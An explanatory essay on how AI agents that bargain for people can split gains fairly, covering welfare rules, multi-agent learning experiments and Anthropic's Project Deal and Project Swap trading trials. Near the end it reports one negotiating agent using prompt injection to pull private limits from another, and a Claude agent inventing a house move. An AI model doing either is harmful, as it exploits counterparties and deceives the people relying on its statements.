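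The researchers mostly accept these limits. In *Who Should Make the Rules That Govern AI?* (Nautilus, 2023), Weidinger and her co-author Iason Gabriel call their study a proof of concept with relatively few participants, and say that settling the principles requires democratically legitimate means. Their team told Dolan, in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”* (2023), that they would like the experiment repeated with other uses of AI and in other cultures. Koster and colleagues likewise present their method as a way to develop policies, and would leave implementing them to elected representatives.

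Some difficulties would remain even with more participants. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that people who know their behaviour will be used to train a rule may act differently to influence the result. They also describe voting as a limited version of democracy because it leaves out deliberation. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) discusses one remedy, an AI mediator that drafts a statement of the group's view and revises it in response to members' criticisms.

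### A procedure in place of axioms

A designer can start from a fair procedure, such as a vote or a choice behind a veil of ignorance, and accept whatever rule people choose, rather than derive one from axioms as Nash did. This makes it easier to explain to users why their agents follow that rule, since people like them chose it. The designer also doesn't have to decide between the axioms of independence of irrelevant alternatives and monotonicity, which few users have a view on.

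But a vote can't settle a single sale, because the buyer and the seller would each vote for the price that favors them. They have to choose a rule in advance, for many sales. Suppose two people with similar incomes choose the price of the bicycle before they know who will be the buyer. At 60 dollars, each has an equal chance of gaining 40 dollars or nothing, while at 80 each gains 20 for certain. Anyone who dislikes risk would choose 80, which is also the price the Nash rule gives.

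If the veil also hides wealth, someone with an equal chance of being Rita or Pete would instead give Pete all 100 dollars, because that maximizes their expected well-being. The designer therefore influences the result by deciding what the veil hides, just as Nash did by choosing his axioms.

In real markets, people often know their position. Someone who trades used bicycles may well be a buyer one month and a seller the next, but a landlord with twenty flats knows she won't be renting from her tenants. If the users of a rental platform voted on how their agents should set prices, the tenants would outnumber her and could vote for very low rents. She could take her flats off the platform, much as the rich player stopped contributing to the fund.

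## Separately trained agents with different ideas of fairness

A rental platform can at least make every agent on it follow the same rule. Agents from different companies may follow conflicting ones.

Stastny and colleagues studied this problem with a small game. Suppose Nina and Tom want to go to a concert together, and each has an agent that buys one ticket without consulting the other agent. Nina much prefers Bach, and Tom slightly prefers Stravinsky. If the agents choose different concerts, the evening is worth nothing to either of them.

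| | Tom's agent picks Bach | Tom's agent picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Nina's agent picks Bach | Nina 4, Tom 1 | 0, 0 |
| Nina's agent picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | Nina 2, Tom 2 |

The summed-payoff rule picks Bach, because 4 + 1 is more than 2 + 2. A rule that maximises the lower payoff picks Stravinsky. A fair coin toss between the two concerts is worth 3 to Nina and 1.5 to Tom on average. The Nash rule picks the coin toss because the product of these payoffs is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also picks the coin toss, because it gives each person three quarters of their highest possible payoff.

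If Nina's agent maximises the sum and Tom's maximises the lower payoff, they buy different tickets and both people get nothing. Two selfish agents might have done the same. But the agents also fail if they swap rules, because Nina's agent then picks Stravinsky, which Tom prefers, while Tom's picks Bach, which Nina prefers.

Agreement is hard in this game because the payoffs are asymmetric. If Bach were worth 3 to Nina and 2 to Tom, and Stravinsky were worth 2 to Nina and 3 to Tom, a fair coin toss would be acceptable under every impartial welfare function. Impartiality also rules out some demands. For example, no impartial function ranks an outcome worth 1 to one player and 11 to the other above an outcome worth 15 and 10. Stastny and colleagues call the remaining conflicts, in which both sides have a defensible rule, "normative disagreement".

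### Agents that meet strangers

The researchers trained agents with two algorithms that had produced cooperation in simpler games. The first is LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness. An ordinary learning agent adjusts its settings to raise its own reward, as if the other agent's settings will stay the same. LOLA also considers how its adjustment will affect what the other agent learns next. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' settings and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their expected rewards, agent 1 changes its settings by

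δ · ∂*V*₁/∂θ₁ + δη · (∂*V*₁/∂θ₂) · (∂²*V*₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂),

where δ and η control the size of the steps. The first term is ordinary learning. The second multiplies how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's settings by how far agent 1 can influence that change. LOLA doesn't use a welfare function at all.

The second algorithm, approximate Markov tit-for-tat, needs a welfare function. The developer trains a pair of cooperative strategies that maximise the chosen function, plus a punishment strategy that minimises the other agent's reward. The agent starts by cooperating and keeps a tally of what the other agent gains by departing from its cooperative strategy. When the tally gets too high, the agent switches to the punishment strategy for a while. The original version always maximised the sum of the agents' rewards. Stastny and colleagues used both the sum and an inequity-averse version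 of it, with penalties like those Hughes and colleagues used in Cleanup.

They tested the agents in four games:

- In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each agent gains by betraying the other in any one round, but both do better if they cooperate.
- The repeated concert game uses the payoffs in the table above.
- In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent move around a grid. Each earns 1 point for any coin but loses 2 when the other takes a coin of its colour, so they do best by leaving each other's coins alone.
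- In a lopsided version of the Coin Game, the agents can only collect some coins together, and these coins benefit one agent more. Always collecting them gives the largest total. A rule that values equality lets the other agent sometimes take a coin for itself.

The first and third games have a single cooperative outcome that all the usual rules accept. The other two are bargaining problems.

To avoid favouring one rule, the researchers scored each outcome by whichever of their welfare functions *w* rated it highest:

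score = max over *w* of [*w*(outcome) − *w*(failure)] / [*w*(best outcome) − *w*(failure)].

In the concert game, (4, 1) and (2, 2) both score 1, and (0, 0) scores 0.

Agents were tested in self-play, with the partners they trained with, and in cross-play, with agents from other training runs. Agents typically cooperated in both tests when the game had a single cooperative outcome. In the two bargaining problems, cross-play scores fell a little when both agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones.

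Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier draft of this research, give average payoffs for the concert game over 40 pairings:

| Agents | First player (Nina) | Second player (Tom) |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA, trained together | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| LOLA, trained separately | 1.30 | 0.70 |
| Tit-for-tat, both using the sum, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
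| Tit-for-tat, both inequity-averse, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Tit-for-tat, one using each rule | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The LOLA agents lost half of their total payoff in cross-play, although they were all trained with the same algorithm. In some training runs the agents learned to choose Bach, in others Stravinsky, and in others they learned to take turns. All three outcomes would have looked successful to a developer who tested agents only against their training partners.

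In the lopsided Coin Game, the harm from a clash depended on which agent had which rule. The score was 0.12 with one assignment and 0.92 with the rules swapped. This is probably because a sum-maximising agent treats its partner as a cheat when the partner takes a coin to even up their rewards. If the inequity-averse agent is the one that benefits more from the shared coins, there is nothing to punish. The LOLA results in this game are weaker evidence because most runs ended close to equality, so the researchers had to sort them into two "rules" by small differences.

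### Keeping several rules in reserve

Stastny and colleagues then built agents they call norm-adaptive, which hold a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of one. Such an agent starts with one function from its set. If its partner seems to be following a different function, the agent picks again at random from the set. It punishes only behaviour that no function in its set would explain. Two such agents in the concert game have an even chance of matching each evening, so on average they miss one concert before they agree. The agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no function in common.

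Flexibility also invites exploitation. The earlier draft shows this with agents that announce which rules they accept and then choose at random from those on both lists:

| | Tom's agent accepts only the sum | Tom's agent accepts only inequity aversion | Tom's agent accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nina's agent accepts only the sum | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Nina's agent accepts only inequity aversion | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
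| Nina's agent accepts both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If Tom's agent accepts both rules, Nina does better with an agent that insists on the sum, which gets her 4 instead of 3. If Nina's agent accepts both, Tom does better with one that insists on equality. If both developers reason this way, Nina and Tom get nothing.

Stubbornness helps an agent only if it is rare enough among the agents it meets. Suppose a fraction *q* of the agents that Nina's agent meets insist on Stravinsky, and the rest accept both rules. Nina averages 4(1 − *q*) if her own agent is stubborn and 3 − *q* if it is flexible, so a stubborn agent is better for her when *q* is below one third. The threshold is the same for Tom. If exactly a third of the agents on each side were stubborn, stubborn and flexible agents would do equally well, and one meeting in nine would fail.

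More sophisticated agents could not avoid this problem entirely. Suppose Nina's agent maximises the sum of the payoffs and Tom's maximises the lower payoff. If Nina got more than 2 when they clashed, Tom's agent would be exploitable, because she could use her agent against anyone with Tom's rule and get more than the 2 that his rule allots her. By the same reasoning, Nina's agent resists exploitation only if Tom gets no more than 1. Two unexploitable agents can therefore do no better than (2, 1) in this clash. They could reach it by hearing Bach a third of the time and Stravinsky a third of the time, and missing the remaining concerts.

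### Developers who agree in advance

Two developers could avoid the clash by choosing a welfare function together before they train their agents. But Nina's developer would propose the sum and Tom's would propose equality, so they would have to bargain over which to use. They may still agree more easily than their agents would, because they can talk for months and have many future deals at stake.

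*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* explains that even a shared rule may not be enough, because many different pairs of agents can maximise the same welfare function. Suppose both developers choose the Nash rule and both agents learn to alternate between the concerts. If one agent starts with Bach and the other with Stravinsky, Nina and Tom could miss each other every evening.

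Different beliefs can cause failures too. Suppose an agent receives a threat. It would lose 10 by giving in, or 50 by refusing if the threat is real, so it should give in if it thinks the threat is more than 20% likely to be real. If the threatener expects the target to put that chance at 30%, but the target puts it at 10%, the threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, and both end up worse off. The post suggests that developers who can't coordinate everything could at least agree on procedures for the most dangerous encounters.

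The experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's true rewards, which rival companies may not disclose honestly.

### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Another approach lets agents disagree about fairness while making greed unprofitable. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) imagines two programs playing four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. They earn 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. Suppose one program will accept only a deal that gives it 14 and the other program 9. The other program would earn 1 more by accepting than if neither cooperated, but if it did accept, every program that could read its code would make the same demand.

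Suppose the first program sincerely believes that 13 for itself and 11 for the other is fair. Yudkowsky would have the second program refuse that split but accept one that gives the first program 11 and itself 10. Both programs then get more than 8, but the first gets less than the 12 it would have had by cooperating, so it gains nothing by distorting its idea of fairness.

Yudkowsky later described a version that uses probabilities. In the bicycle sale, suppose the buyer's agent considers 80 dollars fair, which would give each side a gain of 20. If the seller's agent demands 90, which would give the seller a gain of 30, the buyer's agent accepts with a probability slightly below 20/30, or two thirds, so the seller expects to gain slightly less than 20. At a price of 95, the probability falls to just under 20/35, or 57%. Always rejecting unfair offers, as some people did in the laboratory,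 also removes the incentive to make them, but it leaves the responder with nothing from such offers, while this buyer still gains almost 7 dollars on average when the seller asks for 90.

In the concert game, an agent that thinks Nina deserves 2 would go along slightly less than half the time with an agent that always insists on Bach. Nina would average just under 2 and Tom just under 0.5. One reply to Yudkowsky's post proposes giving each side what the other thinks is fair for it. For Nina and Tom that is (2, 1), the same as the limit for unexploitable agents. Others in the discussion objected that the demands of Nina's agent would then affect only Tom's payoff, so a careless or spiteful agent could make extreme demands that hurt Tom without lowering Nina's payoff.

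The method has practical limits, some of which Yudkowsky acknowledges. It assumes that each agent already has a definition of a fair outcome. The buyer's agent must know how much the seller gains, and the seller's agent must know that buyers often refuse greedy offers. Refusals also deter the seller less if she can approach other buyers. If three buyers each accept a price of 90 dollars with probability two thirds, a seller who asks them in turn has a 96% chance of selling and an expected gain of about 29 dollars. The risk of refusal then barely deters her, unless each buyer takes the other buyers into account and refuses more often.

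A seller loses a third of her sales even if her agent sincerely considers 90 fair. A developer would also have to explain to a buyer why his agent randomly turned down a bicycle priced 10 dollars below his limit. *Cooperative Oracles* generalises the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes that it doesn't regard as exploitative, but this leaves open where those sets come from.

### Welfare equilibria

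*The Danger Of Arrogance* (Levi, Lu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a different problem with algorithms such as LOLA. These algorithms roughly choose whatever would be best if the other agent watched and then responded in its own interest. This can go badly when both agents do it. In the game of chicken, for example, two drivers head towards each other, each expecting the other to swerve, and both get −100 if neither does.

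The remedy keeps the assumption that the other agent will respond selfishly but changes what the first agent maximises. The first agent chooses the strategy *x* that maximises *w*(*x*, *y*\*(*x*)), where *y*\*(*x*) is the other agent's best response to *x*. The function *w* can be the first agent's own reward, the lower of the two agents' rewards or the negative of the gap between them. When both agents choose this way, the result is a welfare equilibrium.

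In one of their test games, the Tandem Game, even a selfish agent should choose fairness. An agent's own reward depends on both agents' choices as follows:

| | Other agent maximises its own reward | Other agent maximises the lower reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises its own reward | −30 | −6.24 |
| Maximises the lower reward | −11.24 | 0 |

Maximising the lower reward is better in both columns. But Levi and colleagues know of no single welfare function that works well in every game. Maximising the lower reward solves chicken, but it can't be used to choose between the concerts in the symmetric concert game, because the lower payoff is the same at both. Minimising the gap works there but does worse in another of their games.

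They therefore built a program that tries several welfare functions over many practice games and keeps the ones that bring it the most reward. When two copies played chicken against each other, both learned to use the fairer functions. Against a simple learner that didn't account for its opponent's learning, the program learned to be greedy. It treats others fairly only when doing so increases its own reward, so it would probably do little to protect someone with a weaker agent.

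### Making failure cheaper

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (April 2026), DiGiovanni looks for changes that help both sides even if they never agree on what is fair. One concern is that two AI systems could each commit to demanding 60% of a disputed resource before either learns what the other has done.

Suppose two companies dispute 100,000 dollars, and a court would award 55,000 to one and 45,000 to the other after each had spent 15,000 on lawyers. If their agents can predict the verdict, each company saves 15,000 dollars by accepting the predicted split instead of going to trial. Neither has to reduce its demand, so the company with the stronger case keeps its advantage.

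This reduces waste but doesn't make the division fairer. It can also encourage tougher demands, since failure now does less harm. The two sides may also prefer different improvements and have to bargain over which to adopt. The agenda proposes research on both problems, including when each side would agree to such an arrangement.

### Language models from different developers

Language models rarely have an explicit welfare function, but training gives them bargaining habits. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Their coordination rates were fairly similar, between 62% and 85%, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation rate than its size or generation.

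These habits also changed between versions. Cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over four versions. So two companies' agents could work well together today but clash after a routine update.

Their bargaining was more uniform. When models from different developers met, average demands stayed between 32% and 51% of what was available, however cooperative the models were in other games. In a game of simultaneous claims like the one Skyrms simulated, two models that demand 40% each would reach a deal but leave a fifth of the money unclaimed. The uniformity is only mildly reassuring, because an equal split is the obvious answer in such a game and the cross-play covered only 16 models, mostly cheaper ones.

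The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models have had more difficulty with the concert game than with the prisoner's dilemma. Models coordinated significantly better when asked to predict their partner's move before choosing their own. The evidence comes from older models, such as Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4 rarely discovered that the players could take turns.

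Some models may lean towards the summed-payoff rule without anyone choosing it. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents told to maximise their own rewards over several rounds tended to maximise the total when they were also told that one side's gain need not be the other's loss. If most models share this habit, they will clash less often, but Tom will often have to listen to Bach.

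Other agents may be too accommodating. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that language models accepted most offers, while agents built on Bayesian statistics bargained aggressively and often rejected offers. According to the study, similar total gains can hide such differences. A principal whose agent accepts almost anything has the same problem as one with a flexible agent in the concert game.

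Researchers have begun to train language models for these situations. The agents in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) practise against stored copies of earlier agents, and a simple learner trained against a finished agent failed to exploit it. But the study covers social dilemmas, where the main danger is betrayal, so resistance to exploitation doesn't show that an agent can handle an honest disagreement about fairness. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025) tests separately fine-tuned models against each other. It also finds that fine-tuned models tend to settle on one outcome in coordination games, which helps only if their partners have settled on the same one. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) includes a version of the concert game but puts identical models on both sides, so it can't show whether models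 from different developers would clash.

Agents that can talk might also argue about the rule itself. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to discuss which axioms they accept, and *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* gives its debating agents opposing ethical views. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes that negotiating agents make value-based commitments to each other, but leaves open how to stop an agent from falsely claiming to be principled.

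### Choosing the rule that others use

Until agents can settle such disagreements themselves, a developer has to consider which rules other developers have chosen. Suppose a fraction *s* of the agents that Nina and Tom's agents might meet maximise the sum, the rest maximise the lower payoff, and none of them is flexible. Nina's and Tom's own agents would then average:

| Own agent's rule | Nina | Tom |
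|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4*s* | *s* |
| Lower payoff | 2(1 − *s*) | 2(1 − *s*) |

Nina does better with the sum once more than a third of the other agents use it, but Tom does so only when more than two thirds use it. If 80% use it, Tom's agent gets him 0.8 per concert by following the sum and 0.4 by insisting on equality. Even a developer who cares only about Tom would therefore choose the sum, although it gives him the concert that is worse for him.

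A flexible agent would do better still, because it could match either kind of partner and get Tom 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. But it would give the other developers no reason to stop using the sum. A company with a large market share could change which rule the other developers find worthwhile, but a small one serving mostly people in Tom's position would have to accept the common rule or lose deals.

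Developers whose customers are equally likely to be in either position have less reason to disagree about which rule to use. Each customer would average 2.5 per concert if all agents maximised the sum of the payoffs, 2.25 if they all used the Nash rule and 2 if they all maximised the lower payoff. Any of these is much better than the zero customers get when two agents' rules conflict, so these developers have good reason to publish their agents' rules and test their agents against each other before release.

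## Language-model agents that trade for people: Project Deal and Project Swap

In a one-week test in December 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had Claude agents trade with each other for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. The agents sold things the employees no longer wanted and bought things from their colleagues. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports what the agents agreed and what happened when some employees had a weaker agent without knowing it.

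### A classified market without people

Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic put the answers into each agent's instructions and gave the agent $100 to spend. The agents then took turns in a channel on the company's Slack, where they could list an item, make an offer or close a deal. They couldn't consult the employees they represented, even during a bidding war.

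Anthropic ran four of these markets in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most advanced model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5 or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, meaning its deals would be carried out. Participants didn't learn which one it was until they had filled in a survey about all four. In that market, the agents made 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, worth just over 4,000 dollars in total, and the employees then met to hand over the goods.

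The 4,000 dollars is the total amount paid, which differs from the surplus because a higher price raises that total without raising the joint gain. The snowboard sale may have produced no surplus, because the man whose agent bought it already owned the same model.

### What a stronger agent is worth

Anthropic assigned the models at random, so the mixed markets separate the effect of an agent's strength from the effects of other kinds of bargaining power. Someone who had Opus in one market and Haiku in the other had the same belongings, budget and deadline in both.

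People represented by Opus completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku, a difference that would very rarely occur by chance. Items listed by Opus agents were also about 7 percentage points more likely to sell, but that result was just short of statistical significance.

To measure the effect on prices, Anthropic looked at the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. Opus sellers got 2.68 dollars more than Haiku sellers for the same item, and Opus buyers paid 2.45 dollars less than Haiku buyers. Those are sizeable amounts in a market where the median price was 12 dollars and the mean was about 20. Adding the two estimates gives the expected price compared with a sale between two Haiku agents:

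| | Haiku buyer | Opus buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku seller | Same | $2.45 lower |
| Opus seller | $2.68 higher | $0.23 higher |

The buyer and the seller each do better with Opus than with Haiku, whichever model the other uses. If both switch from Haiku to Opus, the price barely changes. If Opus cost each side a dollar more per sale, both would still want it. But if both used it, each would end up about a dollar worse off than if both had used Haiku, unless the stronger agents also found them more deals worth making.

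There is little sign that Opus agents increased the total number of deals. The real market, where everyone had Opus, accounted for 186 of the 782 deals in the four markets, while the other three averaged 199. So the extra deals that Opus users made in the mixed markets may have come largely at the expense of Haiku users. That is a guess from one market, and the number of deals could easily vary by a dozen by chance.

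The table also suggests that the gap in ability between two agents matters more than how capable they are. This supports the proposal mentioned earlier to let agents deal only with others of similar ability.

Anthropic assigned models at random but not deals. It cautions that if Opus is better at spotting promising buyers, the price estimates overstate how much it gains by haggling. For example, Opus asked 60 dollars for a lab-grown ruby, several buyers competed, and the ruby sold for 65. Haiku asked 40 for the same ruby, and a buyer talked it down to 35. Some of Opus's advantage came from competition between buyers, which tends to get an item to someone who values it more.

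A broken folding bicycle gives a cleaner comparison, because the same person sold it to the same buyer in both markets. Haiku sold it for 38 dollars and Opus sold it for 65, so the seller's extra 27 dollars came entirely from the buyer.

### The same total at 38 and 65 dollars

Suppose the owner of the folding bicycle would have accepted 30 dollars and the buyer would have paid 80.

| Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Total | Product |
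|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 8 | 42 | 50 | 336 |
| 55 | 25 | 25 | 50 | 625 |
| 65 | 35 | 15 | 50 | 525 |

A test that scored agents on total surplus would give all three sales full marks, even though the buyer takes 84% of the gain at 38 dollars. The Nash product differs across the sales, reaching 54% of its maximum at 38 dollars and 84% at 65 dollars. If a test reports both measures, a developer can distinguish agents that miss good deals from agents that make them on lopsided terms.

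Anthropic's average effects lead to a similar pattern. In a sale with a $10 surplus that two equally strong agents would split evenly, an Opus seller would get about $7.70 and a Haiku buyer would get the remaining $2.30.

Even the product leaves out how many deals each agent makes if a developer calculates it one deal at a time. Suppose every deal splits 10 dollars evenly, but one person's agent makes six deals and another's makes four. The first person gains 30 dollars and the second gains 20, even though each deal was fair. Since Haiku users made about two fewer deals each, a fairness rule for prices would have corrected only part of their disadvantage. A better test would add up what each principal gained over the whole week.

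Rankings of models by bargaining success leave out how the other side fares. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes a Yale project on which of five leading models comes out ahead when two agents bargain, although the university's announcement names neither the models nor the winner. Such a ranking would interest someone choosing an agent, but when two agents divide a fixed amount, anything a principal gains by using a higher-ranked model is someone else's loss.

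### Why the people with Haiku didn't mind

After the trading, participants rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku agents 4.06. People represented by Opus agents were slightly more satisfied with their deals, by about a fifth of a point on a seven-point scale, but the difference could easily have been chance.

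Anthropic concludes that people with weaker agents may not realise they are worse off. That is plausible, since someone who sells a broken bicycle for 38 dollars has no obvious reason to think that another agent would have got 65. But the average fairness ratings are weak evidence for it. If the two ends of the scale stood for seller and buyer, a deal rated very unfair to the seller and another rated very unfair to the buyer would average 4, which means perfectly fair. Haiku users sold too cheaply and also paid too much, so their complaints would have cancelled out.

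The survey also asked people to rank the four markets by what they had bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. The difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so a survey this small could have missed a real preference. People may also care more about which things they got than about a few dollars' difference in price.

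Satisfaction scores would be a poor substitute for measuring gains. A company that gave paying customers Opus and everyone else Haiku could get nearly identical ratings from both groups. Customers who can't tell the difference have no reason to complain or switch, so competition between companies may do little to close the gap in gains. In Anthropic's survey, 46% of respondents said they would pay for an agent like the one they had.

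### Instructions to haggle hard

Some employees asked their agents to be friendly, because the other side would be a colleague. Others told theirs to open with low offers and negotiate hard. The aggressive instructions made no statistically significant difference to whether an item sold or to what buyers paid.

Items from aggressive sellers sold for about 6 dollars more, but those sellers had also named higher asking prices in their interviews, by about 26 dollars on average. Once Anthropic accounted for asking prices, the difference fell to about 1 dollar, which could be due to chance.

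Instructions may still matter. Anthropic estimates that aggressive buyers paid 56 cents more, but the p-value it reports (0.778) implies a wide margin of error, from a saving of about 3 dollars to an extra cost of about 4. That range includes a saving as large as the one from having Opus. People also chose their own instructions, so those who chose aggressive ones may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also cites a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which people's prompting affected how well their agents performed.

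### A book for everyone

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (September 2026) describes a more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked with Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and haggled over the books on a trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

Each person also ranked ten books, so Anthropic could check the agents against the people they represented. This is better than judging agents by price, because it measures what each person wanted. Anthropic then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. Again, the model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did.

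In Project Swap, by contrast, agents told to be tough and ruthless had a slight edge, according to 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), a Chinese account of *Financial Times* reporting. The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Repeating a market dozens of times can reveal an effect too small to show up in four runs, and in Project Swap the researchers themselves varied the instructions.

Some of the more cooperative agents accepted books that their principals had ranked lower so that every agent could get a book.

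Whether a concession like this is a good idea depends on the welfare function. Suppose a first choice is worth 10 points, a second choice 9, and so on down to 1, and getting no book is worth 0. Ana's agent can take her first choice, which leaves Ben with no book, or settle for her seventh so that Ben gets his sixth.

| | Ana | Ben | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent takes her first choice | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
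| Ana's agent concedes | 4 | 5 | 9 | 20 |

The summed-payoff rule leaves Ben with nothing, while the Nash rule and maximin both favour the concession. At least in cases like this one, then, an agent that concedes so that nobody misses out is acting more like one that follows the Nash rule or maximin than like one trained to maximise summed payoffs.

However, the points are made up. A ranking shows that Ana prefers her first choice to her seventh, but not by how much. If her first choice were worth 7 points to her instead of 10, the concession would be better by the sum too. The concession also leaves Ana worse off, and she may reasonably ask why her agent is being generous with her book. The answer depends on what an agent owes its own client.

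### Agents that know too little

The agents ranked 61% of pairs of books in the same order as their principals did. Ten books make 45 pairs, so an agent got about 27 right, where guessing would get 22 or 23. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for a five-minute chat, but it is still an unreliable basis for dividing surplus.

To see why, suppose two agents agree to swap books because each believes the person it represents will prefer the other book. If each belief is right 61% of the time and the errors are independent, both people get a book they prefer in only 37% of swaps, one gains and the other loses in 48%, and both lose in 15%. A swap that looks fair to both agents can therefore easily be unfair to the people, though agents would probably do better than this when a person's preference is strong.

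According to Anthropic, the market fell short mostly because the agents lacked information about their participants, and much less because of how they traded. If that holds in other markets, interviewing people for longer might help them more than improving the bargaining formula. Even in a simple sale, an agent using a formula to split the surplus evenly has to know the lowest price the seller would accept and the highest the buyer would pay, and each side knows only one of them.

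### What an agent should keep to itself

Agents could tell each other their limits, and some in Project Deal did so without being asked. The agent for the buyer of the folding bicycle advertised for any kind of bike and said it had up to 100 dollars for the right one. In one of the all-Opus markets, the seller's agent asked for 75 dollars, the buyer's agent offered 55, and they agreed on the midpoint, 65. The agent that wanted the ping-pong balls offered 3 dollars and said in the same message that its limit was just under 5.

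Neither disclosure seems to have done much harm among friendly colleagues. A tougher seller could have asked $4.99 for the ping-pong balls, and the buyer's agent had already admitted that it could pay that much.

Meeting in the middle is also less fair than it looks, because the midpoint between two offers can be far from the midpoint between the two sides' limits. The bicycle's price of 65 dollars was halfway between the two offers. If the seller's agent had opened at 95 and the buyer's agent had still offered 55, the midpoint would have been 75. An agent that always splits the difference therefore rewards whoever opens with the more extreme price.

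An agent can often help both sides by saying which things its principal wants, and this is much safer to share than how much those things are worth to the principal. The bicycle lock discussed earlier was worth 5 dollars to the seller and 15 to the buyer. If the buyer's agent mentions that he would like a lock, the two sides can add it to the deal and create another 10 dollars of surplus. If the agent also mentions that he would pay 15, the seller can charge 15 and keep the whole gain.

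An agent can't apply the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky or equal-gains rule for a fair division without knowing roughly the worst terms each side would accept. Rubinstein's model avoids this problem only by assuming that both sides know everything relevant about each other.

The other side also has a reason to attack an agent that knows its principal's limit. 凤凰网 describes research by Michelle Vaccaro of Harvard Business School, who ran more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, including some over job contracts and leases. In one negotiation, an agent tried to get private information from the other through prompt injection, which means putting instructions in a message in the hope that the receiving model will obey them. A longer interview helps an agent find deals its principal will like, but it also gives the agent more private information that another agent could extract.

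An agent also can't rely on what the other agent tells it. In Project Deal, two agents arranged for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, and one of them apologised for a slow reply by saying it had been busy moving into a new place. Anthropic suspects that the model was imitating a person chatting online. An agent that makes up a house move might also make up a lowest acceptable price, without intending to cheat.

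### A neutral program that sets the price

The marketplace could solve part of this by collecting both limits privately and announcing only a price halfway between them. Anthropic could already have done something similar, since Claude had interviewed both sides. Secrecy would prevent leaks, but people could still misreport their limits. If the seller from the first bicycle example reports a limit of 90 dollars instead of 60, and the buyer honestly reports 100, the price rises from 80 to 95.

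In 1983, the economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson calculated how large such exaggeration would be. Suppose each side's true limit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, and neither knows the other's. The price is halfway between the two reports, and there is no sale if the seller's report is higher than the buyer's. In their solution, a seller with a true limit of *c* reports 2*c*/3 + 25, and a buyer with a true limit of *v* reports 2*v*/3 + 8.33.

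We can check that the seller has no reason to change her report. The buyer's report is equally likely to be anywhere from 8.33 to 75. If she raises *s* by a dollar, the price goes up by 50 cents for every buyer whose report is still above hers, a range of 75 − *s* dollars. But she loses the buyers within that one dollar, and with each of them a gain of *s* − *c*. The two effects balance when

*s* − *c* = (75 − *s*)/2, so *s* = 2*c*/3 + 25.

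The same reasoning gives the buyer's formula. A seller who would accept 60 dollars reports 65, and a buyer who would pay 80 reports 61.67. The sale falls through, although it would have made them 20 dollars better off in total.

With these reports, a sale happens only if the buyer's true limit is at least 25 dollars above the seller's. About 44% of worthwhile sales fail, but these are the ones with the least to gain, so the two sides still get 84% of the surplus that honest reports would have produced. In the same year, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no other procedure can do better on average in this case if both sides are free to refuse and no outsider puts in money. Agents can't get around this limit by bargaining more cleverly, because each principal still stands to gain from exaggerating.

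A marketplace can remove the incentive to lie by fixing the price in advance. If every sale is at 50 dollars, neither side can change the price by lying, so each may as well accept whenever 50 is better than no deal. This captures only 75% of the possible surplus, because a seller who won't accept less than 60 dollars can't trade with a buyer who would pay 80. It can also split the surplus from a sale unevenly. If a seller who would have taken 10 dollars trades with a buyer who would have paid 55, the seller gains 40 dollars and the buyer gains 5.

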